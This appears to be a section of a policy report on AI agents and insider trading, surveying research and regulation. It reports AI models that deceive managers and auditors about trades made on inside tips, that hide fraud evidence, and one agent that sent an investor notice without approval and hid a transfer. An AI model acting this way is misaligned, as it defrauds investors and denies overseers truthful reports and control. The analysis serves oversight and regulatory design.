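The insider trading result was hard to reproduce. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) at the Bank of Italy worked on a related test about misusing customers' money, after early attempts to replicate the insider trading had failed. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) found one possible reason. Changes as small as paraphrasing a sentence moved three models from never breaking the law in the trading scenario to breaking it in 70% to 88% of runs.

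Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the experiment with seven open-weight models, all well behind the current leaders. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. Teams of three agents, which split the work of gathering information, recommending a strategy and making the decision, traded on it in 68.2% of runs. When the scenario threatened the organization's survival, the figure for teams was 95.6%. Both single agents and teams hid the reason for the trade in about 91% of the cases where they made it.

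The researchers trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about shares, and then had a smaller honest model correct their answers. As a result, the proportion of team runs in which the deception continued after a direct question fell from 62% to 15%.

Claude models did not trade on the tip in tests by Henselmans and colleagues. But the scenario has been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned it in training. *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* therefore recommends unpublished tests and several wordings of each prompt.

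The closest evidence on the most capable models is about fraud more than tips. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations, though it deceived less often than the older o3. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro followed instructions to suppress evidence of fraud and violence in nine of ten runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 always refused.

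*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked for Marcus, the founder of a failed startup, who had moved $35,000 to his own account. Without the lawyer's approval, the model sent investors a notice of how much money was left to distribute. It also left the transfer out of a reply to one investor and removed it from a spreadsheet. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it declined to send the notice. The case shows that such conduct is possible, but it doesn't show how common it is, because the researchers were searching for failures.

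### The same trade without a tip

In Apollo's experiment, an employee's message gave the agent an insider tip about a merger, which it was forbidden to trade on. If an information barrier had blocked the message, the agent would have had no tip to conceal. A model that infers the merger from public filings raises a different problem, because its trade is probably legal and no information barrier would prevent it.

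As models get better at inferring mergers from public information, it also becomes harder to spot when they lie about trades based on inside information. In one run described by Onyame and colleagues, a Llama model told its manager that its algorithms had identified strong potential in the company from market trends. A manager could be suspicious of that answer because the model was poor at predicting mergers. The same answer from a model that often predicts them correctly would be believable, and might be true.

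The manager could check by rerunning the system without the tip, but Manabat observes that a real overseer, unlike Apollo's researchers, doesn't know which tip to look for. The firm would need a record of every message the agent received, including those that seemed irrelevant at the time.

### Whose knowledge and intent?

Insider trading is fraud, so US law requires intent, though most courts also accept recklessness. No court treats software as capable of either. A court must therefore decide which people's knowledge counts.

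In Apollo's scenario, the employee who sent the tip knew it was confidential and sent it to a system that could trade. A court could attribute that knowledge to the firm even if the manager was completely deceived. The case is harder if the tip arrived in an automatic feed that nobody read, because prosecutors would have to show that whoever connected the feed was reckless. The SEC can also seek penalties from a firm that recklessly ignored the likelihood of insider trading by a person under its control, but a trading model isn't a person.

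Evidence of a model's own intent might fill the gap, but *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that false reports alone can't establish intent. A program that used separate coin flips to decide whether to trade and whether to admit the trade would look deceitful a quarter of the time. Shkolnikov tested two open-weight models in a version of Apollo's scenario and found that their preference for concealment was higher when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points in one model and 13 in the other. This is evidence that the chance to mislead her affected the answer.

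But the scenario had also supplied the role and the goal, so Shkolnikov concludes that the experiments don't show that the model has a deceptive objective of its own. This matters a lot to researchers who worry about models with their own goals, but it should matter less to a court, because if the goal came from a prompt that someone at the firm wrote, the court can ask what that person should have expected.

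### Checks before an agent acts

Manabat argues that each financial firm should write a policy specifically about AI and insider trading. The policy would restrict staff to approved systems that don't train on what staff type, and require regular audits of the systems and their outputs. Staff would also learn how to prompt agents without putting them under the kind of pressure that Apollo used. Manabat suggests having systems write out their reasoning, though models often leave out what influenced them.

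The most important proposal is that a human should approve every action an agent selects. The firm could enforce this by giving agents no access to live trading platforms or messaging tools. Because the human reviews actions, this check doesn't require tracing the agent's sources. It would stop an agent from selling shares based on the leaked calendar if the person approving the sale recognized the problem.

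The person approving a trade may see only the agent's report, and in Apollo's experiment the report was usually false. A fund that makes thousands of trades a day can't examine each one, but it could require approval only for unusually large trades, or for trades in companies on which another part of the firm has confidential information. Banks already keep lists of such companies. Human approval also doesn't help if the approver is the wrongdoer, as Marcus was.

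A written policy also carries legal risk. In Panuwat's case, the SEC relied on the wording of his employer's policy to show that he had a duty. Manabat notes that an AI policy might similarly help regulators bring cases against people who misuse a firm's systems. But this gives a cautious firm a reason to keep its policy vague.

### Should regulators test a model's power to infer?

Outside testers already examine some models before release. *Scheming research* reports that Apollo Research assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Unlike these tests of what a model tends to do, a test of inference would measure what it can work out.

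Regulators could test a model's ability to infer secrets by using ones that have since come out. They might choose 500 drug trials that ended after the model's training did, give the model only the public records available a month before each result was announced, and ask for the probability that the trial failed. They would score how many failures the model found and how often it was right when it was confident, then compare it with experienced analysts who had the same records. To test inferences about personal traits such as illness, they would need volunteers who had agreed to reveal the answers, with sick and healthy people in realistic proportions. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) addresses a narrower question, about trades like Panuwat's.

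The model should have search tools during the test, since most deployed agents do. It should also work on a long series of tasks, because an agent may collect clues over months. *PrivacyFlow* found no earlier privacy benchmark that followed one agent through a sequence of tasks in a changing environment.

Setting a pass mark for tests of inference would be a mistake, because a regulator that blocked models for inferring too well would block the most useful ones. A model's score would go out of date whenever a developer added a tool or a data source. Anyone could also download an open-weight model that had never been tested.

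The scores would still be useful evidence. Suppose a fund correctly predicts ten failed trials in a row and credits its model. If tests show that the model is right 70% of the time when it is confident enough to trade, and the ten trials were independent, the chance of such a streak is 0.7^10, or about 3%. That would justify asking for the fund's logs, though it wouldn't prove that the fund had a tip. Dated scores would also help a court decide what competitors could readily have worked out at the time of an alleged theft.

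The case for testing before release is strongest where the law restricts a fact itself. Only the government can compare a model's answers about weapon design with the real secrets, and it can do so privately. If it waits until after release, the model may already have given the answer to thousands of people.

### Are existing duties enough?

There is a good argument that financial firms need no new law. In the EU, rules under the financial markets directive MiFID II require investment firms to test trading algorithms before use, monitor them in real time and keep records. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, holds a firm fully responsible even for algorithms it buys, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). American brokers must supervise their trading whatever technology they use. A firm can decline to deploy an agent it can't supervise, and a firm that has to pay for its agent's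 mistakes has a strong reason to be careful.

Employees also give in to pressure and lie about it, and the law deals with that by making firms supervise them. Manabat knew of no real case in which a misaligned AI system had committed insider trading, so legislators who wrote detailed rules now would be guessing which failures will matter.

Manabat nevertheless considers the existing duties insufficient. An AI agent can't go to prison or feel ashamed, so some of what deters people doesn't deter it. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore known risks, but such suits rarely succeed. Yet the remedy Manabat proposes is a better internal policy. Firms can adopt one without new legislation, and their duty to supervise arguably already requires it. The argument shows that many firms should do more, without showing that the law allows them not to.

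*AI Agent Observability in Finance* identifies a more specific weakness in the European rules on testing and records, which suit algorithms whose logic somebody has written down. An agent's logic isn't written down, and the reasons it gives may be wrong. The supplier can also update the model after the firm has tested it. The usual trading records show what the agent ordered but not why. Regulators could fix much of this with guidance that requires firms to record an agent's inputs and model version and to repeat their tests after every update.

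Duties to test AI systems and keep records are much weaker outside finance. Most American employers don't have to test a recruiting agent before using it or keep a record of what it read. If such an agent inferred an applicant's illness from his photographs and ranked him last, he would probably never find out, and there might be no log for a court to examine.
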